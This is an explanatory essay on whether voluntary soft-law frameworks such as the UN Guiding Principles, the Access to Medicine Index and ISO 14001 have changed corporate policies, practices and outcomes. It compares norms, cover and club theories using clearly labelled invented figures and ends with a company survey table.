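# Whether soft-law corporate responsibility frameworks have changed industry behaviour

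## What soft-law frameworks are and what counts as a change in behaviour

Soft law consists of published standards of conduct that no court enforces directly. For companies, these are principles, guidelines and codes that describe how a business should treat workers, customers, patients and the people who live near its sites, beyond what national statutes require. International bodies have drafted such standards since the 1970s, mainly because human rights treaties bind governments and not companies, and most national laws apply only within one country while multinational companies operate in several (Nolan, 2016, *Regulatory framework and Guiding Principles*). People still disagree about whether these standards have changed how companies behave, partly because they count different things as change.

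The difference between soft law and binding law is one of degree. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) grades international rules on three scales: obligation (whether the rule legally binds anyone), precision (how exactly it defines the conduct required) and delegation (whether a court or other third party has authority to interpret and apply it). A national statute that caps emissions of a pollutant scores high on all three. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a security accord between the Cold War blocs, was moderately precise but explicitly non-binding, and it delegated almost no authority. On these scales, even a binding treaty is partly soft if its wording is vague. Writers on corporate conduct mostly use "soft law" more narrowly, for standards that are not legally binding, however precise.

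Abbott and colleagues note in that article that a non-binding text can have exactly the same content as a statute, so "soft" describes a rule's legal force, not how demanding it is. They also deliberately leave compliance out of their definition, since including it would make it impossible to ask whether legal force produces obedience. Similarly, a soft-law standard's lack of legal force does not settle whether companies follow it.

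Soft law can include a complaints procedure. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published guidelines for multinational companies since 1976, and since 2000 outsiders have been able to complain about a company to a government office called a National Contact Point. Nolan describes a 2013 case in which Privacy International and other groups told the British office that Gamma International had supplied spyware to agencies of Bahrain's government, which had allegedly used it against pro-democracy activists. In 2015 the office found that Gamma had no human rights policy and had not done appropriate checks. The office could publish that finding and follow it up a year later, but it could not make Gamma change anything.

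At its other edge, soft law borders on marketing. Outsiders can't hold a company to a statement in its annual report that it cares about patients. A standard describes conduct specifically enough that someone could show the company fell short, and it carries more weight if the company did not write it alone. Many companies began adopting codes in the 1990s, and Nolan suggests that some hoped to head off campaigns like the boycott of Nestlé over its marketing of breast-milk substitutes. Companies or their trade associations often drafted these codes without outsiders, and doubts about the codes' legitimacy led to others written jointly with unions and campaign groups. The broader term "voluntary scheme" covers any code, pledge, ranking or framework that companies join, follow or answer to by choice.

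### The UN Guiding Principles

The UN Guiding Principles, the best-known piece of corporate soft law, followed a failed attempt at stricter rules. In 2003 a UN expert body adopted draft "Norms" that made companies responsible for securing human rights. Business groups lobbied against them, and in 2004 the UN Commission on Human Rights declared that the Norms had no legal standing. The following year the Secretary-General appointed John Ruggie, a political scientist at Harvard, to clarify what could be expected of companies. He presented a framework in 2008, and in June 2011 the UN Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed the 31 principles that put it into operation. Ruggie (2017) writes in *The Social Construction of the UN Guiding Principles* that neither the Council nor its predecessor had ever before endorsed a normative text that governments had not negotiated themselves. Because the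 principles create no binding obligations of their own, he attributes their force to that endorsement and to the support of business and other groups. He adds that governments have already written parts of them into law.

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) have three pillars. Under Principle 1, states must protect people against human rights abuse by third parties, including companies, through policy, legislation, regulation and courts. A state is not automatically responsible for a private company's abuses, but it may breach its treaty obligations if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate and punish them. Under Principle 11, companies should respect human rights, which means avoiding harm to other people's rights and dealing with any harm in which they have a part. This responsibility applies to companies of every size, and weak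 local government does not reduce it. Good works elsewhere do not offset a failure to meet it, so a mining company cannot make up for poisoning a river by building a school. Under Principle 25, states must make sure that victims have access to effective remedy, primarily through the courts, which company complaint procedures can supplement.

Under the pillars, states "must" protect human rights and provide remedy, because treaties already bind them, while companies "should" respect human rights. Nolan reports that critics complain of too many "shoulds" where "shalls" belong. She adds that loose wording may let a hesitant company carry on as before, though it also lets each company fit its response to its circumstances.

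Under the second pillar, a company should make a public policy commitment approved at its most senior level, have a process for putting right the harm it has caused, and carry out human rights due diligence. Due diligence is the process by which a company finds, prevents, tracks and reports the harm it may do to people. Principle 17 sets its scope and Principles 18 to 21 contain the steps. A company may build due diligence into its ordinary risk management, which looks for threats to the company itself, but only if that process also covers risks to people.

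In a hypothetical case, a drug company plans a clinical trial in a country with few inspectors and hires a local contractor to run it. Under Principle 18, the company should assess who could be harmed and how before the trial starts. Patients might sign consent forms they cannot read, or lose their treatment when the trial ends. The company should draw on expert advice and talk to the patients, or to credible people who know their situation if it cannot reach them.

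Under Principle 19, a company should act on the findings by giving someone at the right level the responsibility and the budget. What it should do depends on its connection to the harm. If its own trial design causes the harm, it should stop causing it. If it contributes, say by setting a recruitment deadline that pushes the contractor to cut corners, it should end its contribution and use its leverage (its ability to change what the contractor does) to reduce whatever harm remains. The hardest case is harm that the contractor does alone. The company then has to weigh how much leverage it has, how severe the abuse is, how much it depends on the contractor, and whether ending the relationship would leave the patients worse off.

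Under Principle 20, the company tracks whether its response is working, using suitable indicators and feedback from the patients. Under Principle 21, it reports externally in enough detail for others to judge whether the response was adequate, without exposing patients or legitimate commercial secrets. The process then repeats because risks change.

A company could complete most of the due diligence steps in the UN Guiding Principles on paper, but tracking means checking that work against results. The preamble gives the objective as "tangible results for affected individuals and communities", so it is fair to judge the principles by what happens to people.

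### Two frameworks for medicines and one for AI

The UN Guiding Principles cover every industry and every right, while three other frameworks are narrower. In 2008 Paul Hunt, then the UN's independent expert on the right to health, published human rights guidelines for drug companies, covering subjects such as pricing, patents, licensing and transparency. Hunt (2008) explained in *The right to health* that nobody had spelled out drug companies' responsibilities, which made it hard to hold them to account, and he warned that without accountability human rights can become "window-dressing". When the draft came out, UN News reported in *UN rights expert unveils draft guidelines for drug companies on vital medicines* (2007) that he did not suggest international human rights law bound the companies.

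The Access to Medicine Index (the Index) also dates from 2008. The Access to Medicine Foundation, a Dutch non-profit, uses it to rank about 20 of the world's largest research-based drug companies on what they do to get their products to people in poorer countries. The Index is a ranking rather than a code of conduct, but each indicator describes the conduct that earns a good score, so in practice it also works as a standard.

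Frontier AI safety frameworks are the newest type of soft-law framework. In them, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish their own rules for testing their most capable AI models and for responding if the models prove dangerous.

### Policy, practice and outcome

A framework can change a company's policies (what it writes), its practices (what it does), or outcomes (what happens to the people affected). A claim that a framework "worked" may refer to any of these.

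Suppose a drug company has a promising new medicine for tuberculosis. In the first year, the directors make the board responsible for access in poorer countries. In the second, the research division draws up an access plan for the drug that lists the countries where the company will seek approval and the price it will ask there. Two years later, the company applies in one of those countries and the regulator registers the drug, which normally has to happen before anyone can sell it. Some time after that, patients begin to take it.

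The board's new role is policy, registration is practice, and the treated patients are the outcome. The access plan is harder to classify. It covers a single product and commits the company to particular countries, so it is much more concrete than a board mandate and could reasonably be called practice. But it is still a written plan, and it doesn't help patients until someone carries it out. This distinction matters when reading the headline figures. *Pharmaceutical companies are showing what's possible on access to medicine*, the Access to Medicine Foundation's announcement of its 2026 Index, reports that 69% of late-stage drug candidates have an access plan, more than triple the share in 2018. That is a large change in what companies plan, but the announcement also acknowledges that the plans vary considerably in scope and that limited reporting on patients makes the impact difficult to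 assess.

The chain can fail at any step. The board may ignore its annual update, the plan may never be carried out, or the regulator may register a drug that no clinic in the country can afford. Researchers call it decoupling when a company adopts a policy without changing the practice it describes. A study that counts only policies cannot detect decoupling, or the opposite case, in which a company with no access policy cuts its price because a rival has entered the market and thousands more people get treatment.

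Policies are by far the easiest of the three to count because companies publish them, but they stop being informative once every company has one. The Access to Medicine Foundation's *Methodology for the 2026 Access to Medicine Index* drops an indicator on company-wide access strategies because all 20 ranked companies now have one. Outcomes are harder to measure, and even the number of patients treated doesn't show whether those patients got better. In the 2026 edition, the Foundation asks companies to publish how they count the patients they reach, with figures broken down by region, disease area or income level, but no longer asks them to measure and report health outcomes.

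### Why credit is hard to assign

Even when a change is real, at whichever level, whether the framework caused it depends on what would have happened without the framework, which nobody can observe. The Access to Medicine Foundation's *20 years of the Index* credits the Index with having "served as a catalyst for change", and points to two decades in which ranked companies moved from scattered charity towards planned access programmes. The fact that companies changed while the Index was ranking them does not by itself show that the Index was the cause, since campaigners, governments, investors and competitors were acting on the same companies in the same years. Ruggie, writing about his own principles, attributes the wider acceptance that companies have human rights responsibilities to many factors, above all growing pressure from civil society and from the people affected.

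Nolan cites a 2014 survey by The Economist in which 83% of 853 senior executives agreed that human rights are a matter for business as well as for governments, and she finds it reasonable to infer that Ruggie's work influenced them. It may have, but without an earlier survey for comparison, we cannot know how many would have agreed anyway.

The usual remedy is to compare companies inside a framework with companies outside it, but this runs into the selection effect, a difference between the two groups that existed before anyone joined. Where companies volunteer, those that already behave well find it easiest to sign up. The Index has a different selection problem because the Foundation chooses the companies. It picks them by revenue, market value and how well their products match the diseases and countries the Index covers, and it may leave out a large company with few relevant products.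 This is sensible if the aim is to put pressure where it could do most good, but it also means that the ranked companies were bigger and more involved in poor-country diseases to begin with, and so perhaps more likely to adopt access policies with or without a ranking.

A researcher might count the companies with an access policy before a ranking begins and again some years later.

| Invented figures: companies with an access policy | Before | After | Change |
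|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked companies | 40% | 85% | +45 points |
| Unranked companies | 30% | 70% | +40 points |

Economists would estimate the ranking's effect with a method called difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the ranking, the ranked companies would have improved as much as the unranked ones did, going from 40% to 80%. They reached 85%, so at most 5 points can be credited to the ranking. Crediting it with the ranked companies' full 45-point rise would ignore the improvement among unranked companies. Comparing only the two groups' final figures would also overstate the effect, because 10 points of the 15-point gap were there at the start.

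Even the 5-point estimate assumes that both groups would have moved alike without the ranking. If large companies were already under more pressure from investors and campaigners, they would have moved faster anyway, and the true effect could be zero. The estimate could also be too low. Some unranked companies may have copied their ranked rivals, in which case the ranking helped to produce the 40-point rise that the method treats as background. The estimate also depends on what "alike" means. Of the ranked companies that started without a policy, 75% adopted one (45 points out of 60), against about 57% of the unranked (40 out of 70). If "alike" means equal rates of adoption rather than equal gains in points, the ranked group would have reached only about 74% without the ranking, and the estimated effect roughly doubles to 11 points. The table cannot show which assumption is right.

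Figures on voluntary schemes come largely from the companies themselves. The Foundation trains the firms it ranks in its methodology, then sends them data requests. It checks some matters against outside evidence, such as court rulings and settlements over corruption or unethical marketing, but for many others it relies on what a company discloses. Ranked companies therefore have a reason to write down and publish practices that unranked companies may follow without mentioning. In a group of 20, one company makes a difference of 5 percentage points, so the whole effect in the table could come from a single ranked firm that published a policy it had long kept internal and changed nothing else.

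## Three views of what voluntary frameworks do

Researchers would disagree about a company that publishes a long-standing internal policy and changes nothing else. Those who hold the norms view would expect its conduct to improve in time, because staff, investors and campaigners can now hold the company to its own words. Those who hold the cover view would suspect that it published the policy to avoid having to change. Those who hold the club view would ask whether anyone will check that the company follows the policy. Few scholars hold any of these views in a pure form, and the same facts often fit more than one.

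### The norms view

Ruggie arrived at the UN Guiding Principles by rejecting two simpler ideas, both of which he called illusions in *Business and Human Rights* (Ruggie, 2013). The first was that a single binding treaty could deal with the whole subject, which he thought expected too much of governments acting together. The second was that voluntary initiatives and sharing good practice would build enough momentum to shift markets, which he thought left governments too little to do.

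Ruggie (2014), in *Global Governance and "New Governance Theory"*, gave his reasons for doubting a treaty. Talks on a UN code of conduct for multinationals began in the mid-1970s, and governments abandoned them a decade later. When he took up his post in 2005, governments and companies did not agree on what the problem was, let alone on a solution. Business had fought the draft Norms. Countries where multinationals are based and countries where they operate wanted different things. Corporate, investment and trade law also shape much of what companies do, and no government was about to let a treaty covering every human right override those laws. Even a ratified treaty would have had trouble reaching companies, because they answer almost entirely to national law. That law treats a parent company and each foreign subsidiary as separate persons, so the parent is generally not liable for what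 a subsidiary does, even if it owns every share.

Ruggie's 2017 paper draws a comparison with climate policy. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets, and scholars of climate governance widely call it a failure. The Paris Agreement of 2015 relies on nonbinding national pledges and regular reviews. Ruggie asks whether the world might now be closer to Kyoto's goals if governments had started with something like Paris, a question nobody can test. He grants that Paris by itself will not meet its temperature target. He also wanted treaties, as "carefully crafted precision tools", and in 2013 he urged governments to state that international bans on gross human rights abuses apply to companies as well as to people.

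Ruggie helped to design the UN Global Compact, a purely voluntary scheme that Secretary-General Kofi Annan launched in 2000. The Compact asks companies to support ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and brings them together to learn from one another. By 2017 it had more than 12,000 participants, including unions, campaign groups and business schools as well as companies. In a survey of corporate participants, two-thirds reported that it was driving their sustainability policies and practices, though they were describing a scheme they had chosen to join. Ruggie defended the Compact as a place for learning that was never meant to regulate anyone. But in *Ten Years After*, Ruggie, Rees and Davis (2021) doubt that voluntary cooperation can go far enough by itself while companies pay their directors and executives in ways that reward a rising share price.

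Ruggie's alternative works through social norms, which are shared expectations about how someone in a given position should behave. Breaking one can seriously harm a company even if it has broken no law. In his account, Nike and Shell both learned that legal permission to operate was not enough. In the 1990s Nike went through years of bad publicity over abuses in the overseas factories that made its shoes and clothes. It responded with a corporate responsibility department, a code for suppliers and factory audits. Shell's case, in Nigeria, was far graver. The Ogoni people had protested for years about oil spills and gas flaring, and in 1995 a military tribunal sentenced their leader, Ken Saro-Wiwa, and eight of his colleagues to hang. Political leaders pressed Shell to use its influence, and Shell replied that it was not its role to get involved with governments. It later lost its Ogoniland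 concession and rewrote its business principles to include support for human rights.

Ruggie reasoned that a company cannot claim to respect human rights unless it has some way to know and show that it does. Human rights due diligence is meant to supply that, because the expectation of respect alone does not tell managers what to do. He expected managers to learn due diligence by trying it. While he was drafting the principles, ten companies tested his ideas for it, and another group of companies ran trial complaints procedures with local people in five countries. He wrote in 2013 that most companies are bad at adding up what human rights failures cost them, because the money is counted in the local site's running costs and senior managers never see it. A company that starts to track harm to people might find that the harm has also been costing it money.

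The norm then spreads to companies that never took an interest in the UN. From 2008 Ruggie tried to persuade other standard-setting bodies to adopt the same language. The OECD copied the corporate part of the UN Guiding Principles almost word for word into its own guidelines, which have a complaints procedure. The International Finance Corporation, the arm of the World Bank that lends to private companies, put key elements into its conditions for borrowers. Commercial banks that follow those conditions account for about three-quarters of the world's project lending, so a mining company that ignores the UN Guiding Principles may still face the same standard when it needs a loan. Political scientists call this spread a norm cascade.

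Outsiders also challenge companies' interpretations of the standard. In early 2017 a group of large investment banks, including Barclays, Deutsche Bank and UBS, published a paper claiming that the UN Guiding Principles gave them very little responsibility for what clients did with their loans or advice. The UN's working group on business and human rights, Ruggie and 38 campaign organisations objected publicly. Ruggie treats the episode as a sign that a standard can acquire an accepted reading without a court to interpret it. A court, however, could also have made the banks act on that reading.

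Ruggie's most surprising example is FIFA, which governs world football. In 2014 it was facing criticism over the World Cups it had awarded to Russia and Qatar, where recruiters and contractors were exploiting migrant workers building the stadiums. Ruggie and Mary Robinson, a former UN human rights chief, wrote to FIFA's president, and FIFA then asked Ruggie for a report. By 2017 it had put a human rights commitment into its statutes, adopted a policy, appointed an advisory board and begun adding human rights criteria to the bidding rules for future World Cups. The European football association did the same for its 2024 tournament. These changes mostly affect what football's governing bodies write and whom they consult, and they help workers on building sites only if they change what contractors do.

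Caroline Rees, who founded the non-profit Shift with Rachel Davis after they advised Ruggie at the UN, writes in *The UN Guiding Principles at 15* (2026) that the principles have led to a "sea change in assumptions and mindsets" among companies and governments. She says that when Ruggie began, most companies assumed that human rights were the state's business and that their own job was to obey local law. She admits that the new language is lip service for some. She also thinks voluntary measures are not enough, because markets keep pushing managers to focus on short-term returns, and she wants governments to legislate.

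Rees's best evidence concerns the European Union's due diligence law. When politicians moved to weaken it in 2025, scores of businesses and business groups argued that its core requirements should stay in line with the UN Guiding Principles. This is stronger evidence than a survey answer because these companies were defending a legal duty. Some of them may have met the standard already and wanted their competitors to bear the same cost. Rees does not estimate how many companies endorse the principles without acting on them, and she has a stake in the principles' success because she co-founded an organisation built around them.

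### The cover view

Many human rights lawyers and campaigners think companies use corporate responsibility programmes to protect themselves. Ruggie fairly summarised their position in 2017: the programmes are self-regulation that companies use to improve their reputations and relieve outside pressure, which makes binding rules less likely. These critics do not think it a coincidence that Nike and Shell, which became the leaders of the corporate responsibility movement, were two of the companies whose reputations most needed repair.

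The theory behind this suspicion predates all the frameworks. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why modern organisations have so many departments, policies and programmes that seem to have little effect on daily work. Researchers kept finding that staff broke the rules, managers left decisions unimplemented, and inspections were too vague to control much. These findings cast doubt on the usual explanation that formal structure exists to coordinate the work.

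Meyer and Rowan proposed that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because the outside world believes a proper organisation has them. They call such beliefs myths because people take them for granted whether or not anyone has shown that the structures work. An organisation that conforms gains legitimacy. It can then raise loans, donations and investment more easily and is more likely to survive, whatever the effect on its output. For example, a university that hires a Nobel Prize winner may attract grants and brighter students even though it gets less teaching for its money. Using an accepted technique also displays responsibility and helps to ward off claims of negligence, and a company's lawyers might hope for similar protection from a human rights policy.

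Organisations have trouble applying the rules they adopt, because general rules fit particular situations badly and cost money to follow. An organisation could refuse the rules, cut itself off from outsiders, admit cynically that the rules do not fit, or promise to reform, but each of these damages its standing or casts doubt on its present arrangements. Decoupling avoids this problem by keeping the official structure while letting people do the work as circumstances require. Managers delegate to professionals and do not check their work too closely. They define goals by activity instead of results ("Hospitals treat, not cure, patients") and avoid collecting data on results. Inspections continue as a ceremony. Decoupling does not require anyone to lie, because staff and outsiders keep up confidence by overlooking anomalies.

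Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling, a gap between formal policy and actual practice, mostly where outsiders cannot easily judge the output. Customers and governments can inspect each car a manufacturer sells, but it is much harder to show that a high school graduate was badly taught. A company's respect for the rights of people in a distant supplier's factory seems similarly hard to judge. The theory also implies that organisations in one industry will look alike on paper while varying widely in practice. It has limits as a criticism, though, because Meyer and Rowan drew most of their examples from schools, hospitals and government agencies. They also saw advantages in decoupling, which lets staff respond to practical needs while the organisation keeps its outside support.

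Surya Deva, a law professor at Macquarie University, is similarly suspicious of the UN Guiding Principles in *Mandatory human rights due diligence laws in Europe* (2023). He calls it impressive that due diligence became the field's common language in 11 years, and thinks its familiar business vocabulary helped to draw companies in. He accepts that due diligence would prevent a significant share of abuses if companies did it meaningfully and regularly, but argues that most have adopted it only on paper. Investors, consumers and campaigners do put pressure on companies, as Ruggie hoped, but Deva finds this pressure patchy and unpredictable, and some kinds of business face little of it.

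Deva also argues that a company could carry out every step of due diligence and still change little, because it runs the process itself, designing the consultation and picking the consultants. The villagers it consults may not understand a long technical report, or may lose a day's wages by coming to the meeting. Due diligence then becomes a way to make a project look legitimate. His example is a steel plant that the Indian company JSW planned in the state of Odisha, on a site that another steelmaker, POSCO, had given up after years of protest by farmers. Thousands of farmers also opposed the new plant. JSW held a public consultation and offered jobs and other livelihoods, and the project went ahead. Deva believes the company took these steps to get the plant built, not to answer the farmers' concerns.

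Deva also sees a drawback in the familiar vocabulary, since companies used to assessing risks to themselves tend to go on doing so. Because the UN Guiding Principles set out a process, they rule out hardly any line of business. Deva doubts that a tobacco company could ever respect all human rights, however careful its due diligence. Under the principles, a company should stop any harm it causes and track whether its response is working, but the company itself decides whether it has caused the harm and does the tracking.

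On the cover view, a firm with a bad record may have more to gain from joining than a well-behaved one, because it is then seen alongside better firms. Critics have raised this about ISO 14001, an international standard under which a company sets up a system for managing its environmental impact and can have outsiders certify it. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), acknowledge that firms with poor records of obeying environmental law can join so long as they pay for the system. If many such firms join, the usual selection effect is reversed, and members could look no better than non-members even where the scheme had improved their behaviour.

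The most serious charge against voluntary frameworks is that they pre-empt regulation. A government under pressure to regulate can point to the voluntary scheme, as can the companies lobbying it, and campaigners can no longer argue that nobody is doing anything. Deva thinks something similar can happen after a government has decided to legislate. He warns that companies which publicly support a due diligence law may be trying to weaken it from the inside, and he notes that businesses have lobbied hard against liability for harm. If the law simply copies the voluntary process, a company might offer its completed paperwork as a defence in court, or settle for "cosmetic compliance". On this reading, businesses' defence of the EU law in 2025 is weaker evidence than Rees thinks. They asked for the law to stay in line with a standard that requires a process but does not guarantee a result, and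 they may have preferred that to something stricter.

Deva welcomes laws that require due diligence, but he wants stronger ones, along with rules that forbid some activities outright and give victims a route to compensation. Nissen (2016), writing when Deva joined the UN working group that promotes the principles, praised him for advocating remedies through the courts. But she thought his earlier attack on the principles' "fundamental problems" was premature and risked discarding what was good in them along with what was bad.

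### The club view

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash think that voluntary schemes can work but that many do not, depending on their rules. Potoski and Prakash (2013) argue in *Green Clubs* that some firms would cut pollution by more than the law requires if customers, lenders or regulators rewarded them for it. Some of those outsiders would like to do so but cannot tell which firms are making the effort. They have little reason to trust a firm's own word, because they cannot see inside its plants and it can go back on its promises. A scheme with published rules and a recognised name gives its members a label that outsiders can trust more. Economists would call the label a club good, because non-members cannot use it and one member's use does not leave less for the others.

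Members earn the label mainly by following the rules. Potoski and Prakash's 2005 paper on ISO 14001 cites an estimate that setting up the required system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to over $100,000 per site. In return, members gained a label that some outsiders recognised. Ford required its suppliers to certify, and a Wisconsin regulator called ISO 14001 the "gold standard" among such schemes, though he added that very few regulators would approve a certified site without scrutiny. Ordinary customers seem to have noticed less, since only one of the three plant managers the researchers interviewed described certification as a signal to consumers. Potoski and Prakash treat this as a general weakness, because the public may not reward members even when they do everything a scheme asks.

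The people who run a scheme also have to decide how strict to make it. Stricter rules make the label worth more, but fewer firms will bear the cost. If every firm joins, the label no longer distinguishes the better ones. LEED, a label for green buildings, deals with this by awarding four grades, from Certified to Platinum. A 2010 paper by the economists van 't Veld and Kotchen, also called *Green Clubs*, models the trade-off formally. Each new member can dilute the label for the rest, while firms are tempted to stay out and enjoy the cleaner environment at others' expense. The paper compares governments, industry and environmental groups as sponsors. It finds that, with perfect monitoring, a government that cannot control a club's size may do better to leave it to industry if the public benefits are low enough.

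*The Voluntary Environmentalists* (Prakash and Potoski, 2006) treats joining a scheme and obeying its rules as separate decisions, with the second likely to depend on whether the scheme monitors members and enforces its rules. When monitoring is imperfect, a member that ignores the rules keeps the label until somebody finds out. Prakash and Potoski call this shirking, and they call outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions "swords" against it.

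The logic comes down to an inequality. Let c be the cost of following the rules, p the chance of being caught breaking them, and s the loss to a firm that is caught, which might include expulsion, bad press and lost customers. A member that complies pays c for certain. A member that cheats pays s with probability p, which is an average loss of p × s. Both have the label in the meantime, so its value cancels out, and a firm that cares only about money complies when

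c < p × s

Suppose complying costs a firm c = 10 and being caught cheating costs it s = 60. If the probability of being caught, p, is 0.1, cheating costs 6 on average, so the firm cheats. If p is 0.2, cheating costs 12 and the firm complies. The firm switches at p = c/s, or about 0.17. If a scheme could not raise p above 0.1, s would have to exceed 100 for the firm to comply. Audits and disclosure raise p, and sanctions raise s. Because the expected loss is p times s, a scheme needs both a chance of detection and a penalty to deter cheating.

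The value of the label does not affect a firm's decision to comply, but it does affect which firms join. If two firms face the same costs and risks, one that gains 30 from the label has more reason to join than one that gains 8.

| Invented figures: average payoff from joining (staying out = 0) | Join and comply | Join and cheat, p = 0.1 | Join and cheat, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that gains 30 from the label | 20 | 24 | 18 |
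| Firm that gains 8 from the label | −2 | 2 | −4 |

At p = 0.1 both firms join and both cheat. The second firm would not have joined if it had to comply, so weak checking has attracted the kind of member that critics complain about. At p = 0.2 the first firm complies and the second leaves. Membership halves but conduct improves, so growth or decline in membership is not a reliable sign of whether a scheme is working.

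The norms view and the cover view can use the same inequality. Suppose Ruggie is right that companies overlook what their conflicts cost them, and that following the rules also saves a firm 5 in previously uncounted losses from strikes and blockades. The net cost of compliance is then 5, which is less than 6, so a firm that learns this will comply even at p = 0.1, with no change in auditing. If its managers would be ashamed to cheat, their shame adds to the right-hand side whether or not anyone catches them.

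The view that frameworks serve as cover fits if outsiders are more likely to notice a missing document than a failure in conduct. Suppose a policy costs 1 to write and outsiders always notice if it is missing, while the practice costs 10 and outsiders catch a failure one time in ten. If being caught in either failure costs 60, the firm writes the policy (1 is less than 60) and skips the practice (10 is more than the expected loss of 6). This separation of policy from practice is called decoupling, and it requires no bad faith beyond comparing these costs. The Global Compact's main sanction also applies to documents. It removes participants that fail to file a progress report two years running, so a company can stay in good standing by filing.

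Potoski and Prakash allow for motives other than money. They list three explanations for why members shirk: they can get away with it, they do not see the rules as legitimate, or they lack the skill and information to follow them. Small firms that join because a big customer told them to are likely examples of the last. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, since an audit does not teach a firm how to comply and training will not stop a firm that is cheating on purpose. A scheme's sponsors therefore have to find out why members are falling short before they can fix the problem.

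Outsiders find it hard to tell strong schemes from weak ones. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, a 2014 conference paper, compared the rules of more than 400 schemes and found that they varied widely. Weak monitoring lets members shirk even where standards are strong, and weak standards let a scheme claim misleadingly that it improves its members as much as other schemes do. Sponsors can also quietly relax the rules once the label has a good reputation, because reputations change slowly. Potoski and Prakash think outsiders have most reason to worry about this when an industry association runs the scheme.

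Some people who accept club theory still defend weak schemes. Green (2015), in *The strength of weakness*, uses the term "pseudo-clubs" for climate initiatives with fluid membership, small benefits and minimal sanctions. They function differently from real clubs, but they are easy to join, so they can attract many users, and they can help solve the technical problems of measuring greenhouse gas emissions. In the inequality, p cannot rise until somebody knows how to measure what members are doing. A scheme that catches nobody today could therefore make it easier to catch cheats later, if someone builds the enforcement.

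### Where the views part

Proponents of all three views agree that companies have written a great many policies, but disagree about whether those policies change practice. On the norms view, conduct follows policy after a delay, as managers learn and outsiders press them. Defenders of a framework can always say that the delay is not over yet, but Rees herself writes that after 15 years we should expect substantive changes in business practice. On the cover view, the gap between policy and practice lasts because it serves the company's interests. On the club view, the gap closes in schemes with real checks and stays open in the rest.

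Proponents of the three views also disagree about what would have happened without the frameworks. Potoski and Prakash judge a scheme by what it adds to the steps a firm would have taken anyway, since some firms cut pollution simply to save money. Ruggie's account is harder to test this way because campaigners were pressing the same companies throughout. Those who believe voluntary frameworks pre-empt regulation argue that the alternative may have been a law, so a framework could do better than nothing and still leave people worse off than the law would have.

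Whether enforcement is needed is perhaps the easiest of these disputes to test. If firms reliably follow rules that nobody enforces, at a real cost to themselves, that would be strong evidence against the club view. The useful test cases fall between full enforcement and none. ISO 14001, for example, checks its members but hardly punishes them, which Potoski and Prakash call a "weak sword" in *Covenants with weak swords* (2005). The norms view does not reject enforcement, and Rees wants more of it, but on this view lenders, investors and public opinion can provide some of the enforcement that courts provide elsewhere.

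Finally, they disagree about whether soft law leads to hard law. Ruggie did not think that norms inevitably become law, but he counted it in his principles' favour that American, British and French legislation had adopted parts of them. Deva calls the due diligence laws of France and four other European countries half-hearted. The order of events cannot settle the disagreement, because a voluntary standard may have prompted the law that followed it or may have delayed and weakened it.

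## Did the UN Guiding Principles change conduct or only policies?

Large companies now talk about human rights in terms taken from the UN Guiding Principles. There is plenty of evidence on changes in their policies and a fair amount on changes in their practices, though nearly all the evidence on practices comes from companies' own answers and publications. There is very little evidence on whether outcomes have changed for the people affected.

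### Policies

Muchlinski (2021) shows in *The Impact of the UN Guiding Principles on Business Attitudes* that companies' public position on human rights has changed considerably since the 1970s. During the talks on a UN code of conduct for multinationals, business representatives concentrated on preventing a binding outcome. The draft's human rights clause seems to have caused little difficulty. As late as 1993, after Amnesty International sent companies operating in China a report on torture there, the chair of a tobacco company replied that it would be "inappropriate" to comment on human rights violations. In 1997 Shell publicly accepted human rights responsibilities, and other firms were moving in the same direction.

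Muchlinski attributes this turn mainly to growing public awareness of companies' part in gross abuses, especially through the campaign against investment in apartheid South Africa and the revelations about Shell in the Niger Delta. Both came well before 2011, so the UN Guiding Principles cannot have caused the first big change in attitude. He credits them with a narrower effect, "institutionalized voluntarism", in which companies still decide whether to take part but have a process to build into their decisions. Rees, however, remembers most companies in 2005 still treating human rights as the state's business. Both accounts can be true, because Muchlinski's main example from the 1990s is a company that campaigners had already singled out.

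In his account, companies now accept that they should avoid and remedy harm, but they still fight victims' claims in court. They have also begun to ask for "safe harbour" clauses in due diligence laws, which would protect a company that has carried out a valid assessment from lawsuits.

Companies' replies to UN human rights experts are some of the most direct evidence that they adopted the principles' vocabulary. The experts write to companies about alleged abuses, and the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, in *Guiding Principles On Business And Human Rights At 10* (2021), counted 174 such communications between 2011 and 2020. Companies replied to 75 and left 99 unanswered. Of the 75 replies, 39 (about half) cited the UN Guiding Principles and 46 described a process for managing risks to people.

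The working group's stocktaking, which also drew on more than 30 consultations and 200 written submissions, found that commitments were spreading beyond the rich countries where they began. On five South-East Asian stock exchanges, 37% of the 50 largest listed companies had publicly committed to respecting human rights by 2019. Among 50 of the world's largest commercial banks, more had human rights policies than ever before, but most of the policies covered only lending to projects. Four in five of the banks met fewer than half of the principles' requirements. Private equity and venture capital firms showed no visible uptake.

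The working group exists to promote the principles, so its criticisms are stronger evidence than its praise. It described an "apparent disconnect" between better policies and due diligence in practice, and concluded that voluntary approaches alone are not enough. FIDH, a federation of human rights groups, wrote in *United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights at 10* that commitments "have largely remained on paper".

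### What companies say they do

In 2019 the European Commission, which was considering whether to propose a law, paid for a survey of what companies were doing. For *Study on due diligence requirements through the supply chain*, Smit, Bright and colleagues (2020) sent a questionnaire to their own contacts, who passed it on to others. Of the 334 companies that responded, 28% completed the whole survey. Their published survey statistics show that only 175 answered the question about current due diligence.

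| Does your company carry out due diligence? | Companies (of 175) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, covering all human rights and the environment | 65 | 37% |
| Yes, but only in certain areas, such as health and safety | 59 | 34% |
| Only for the environment or climate | 13 | 7% |
| None of any kind | 13 | 7% |
| Do not know | 25 | 14% |

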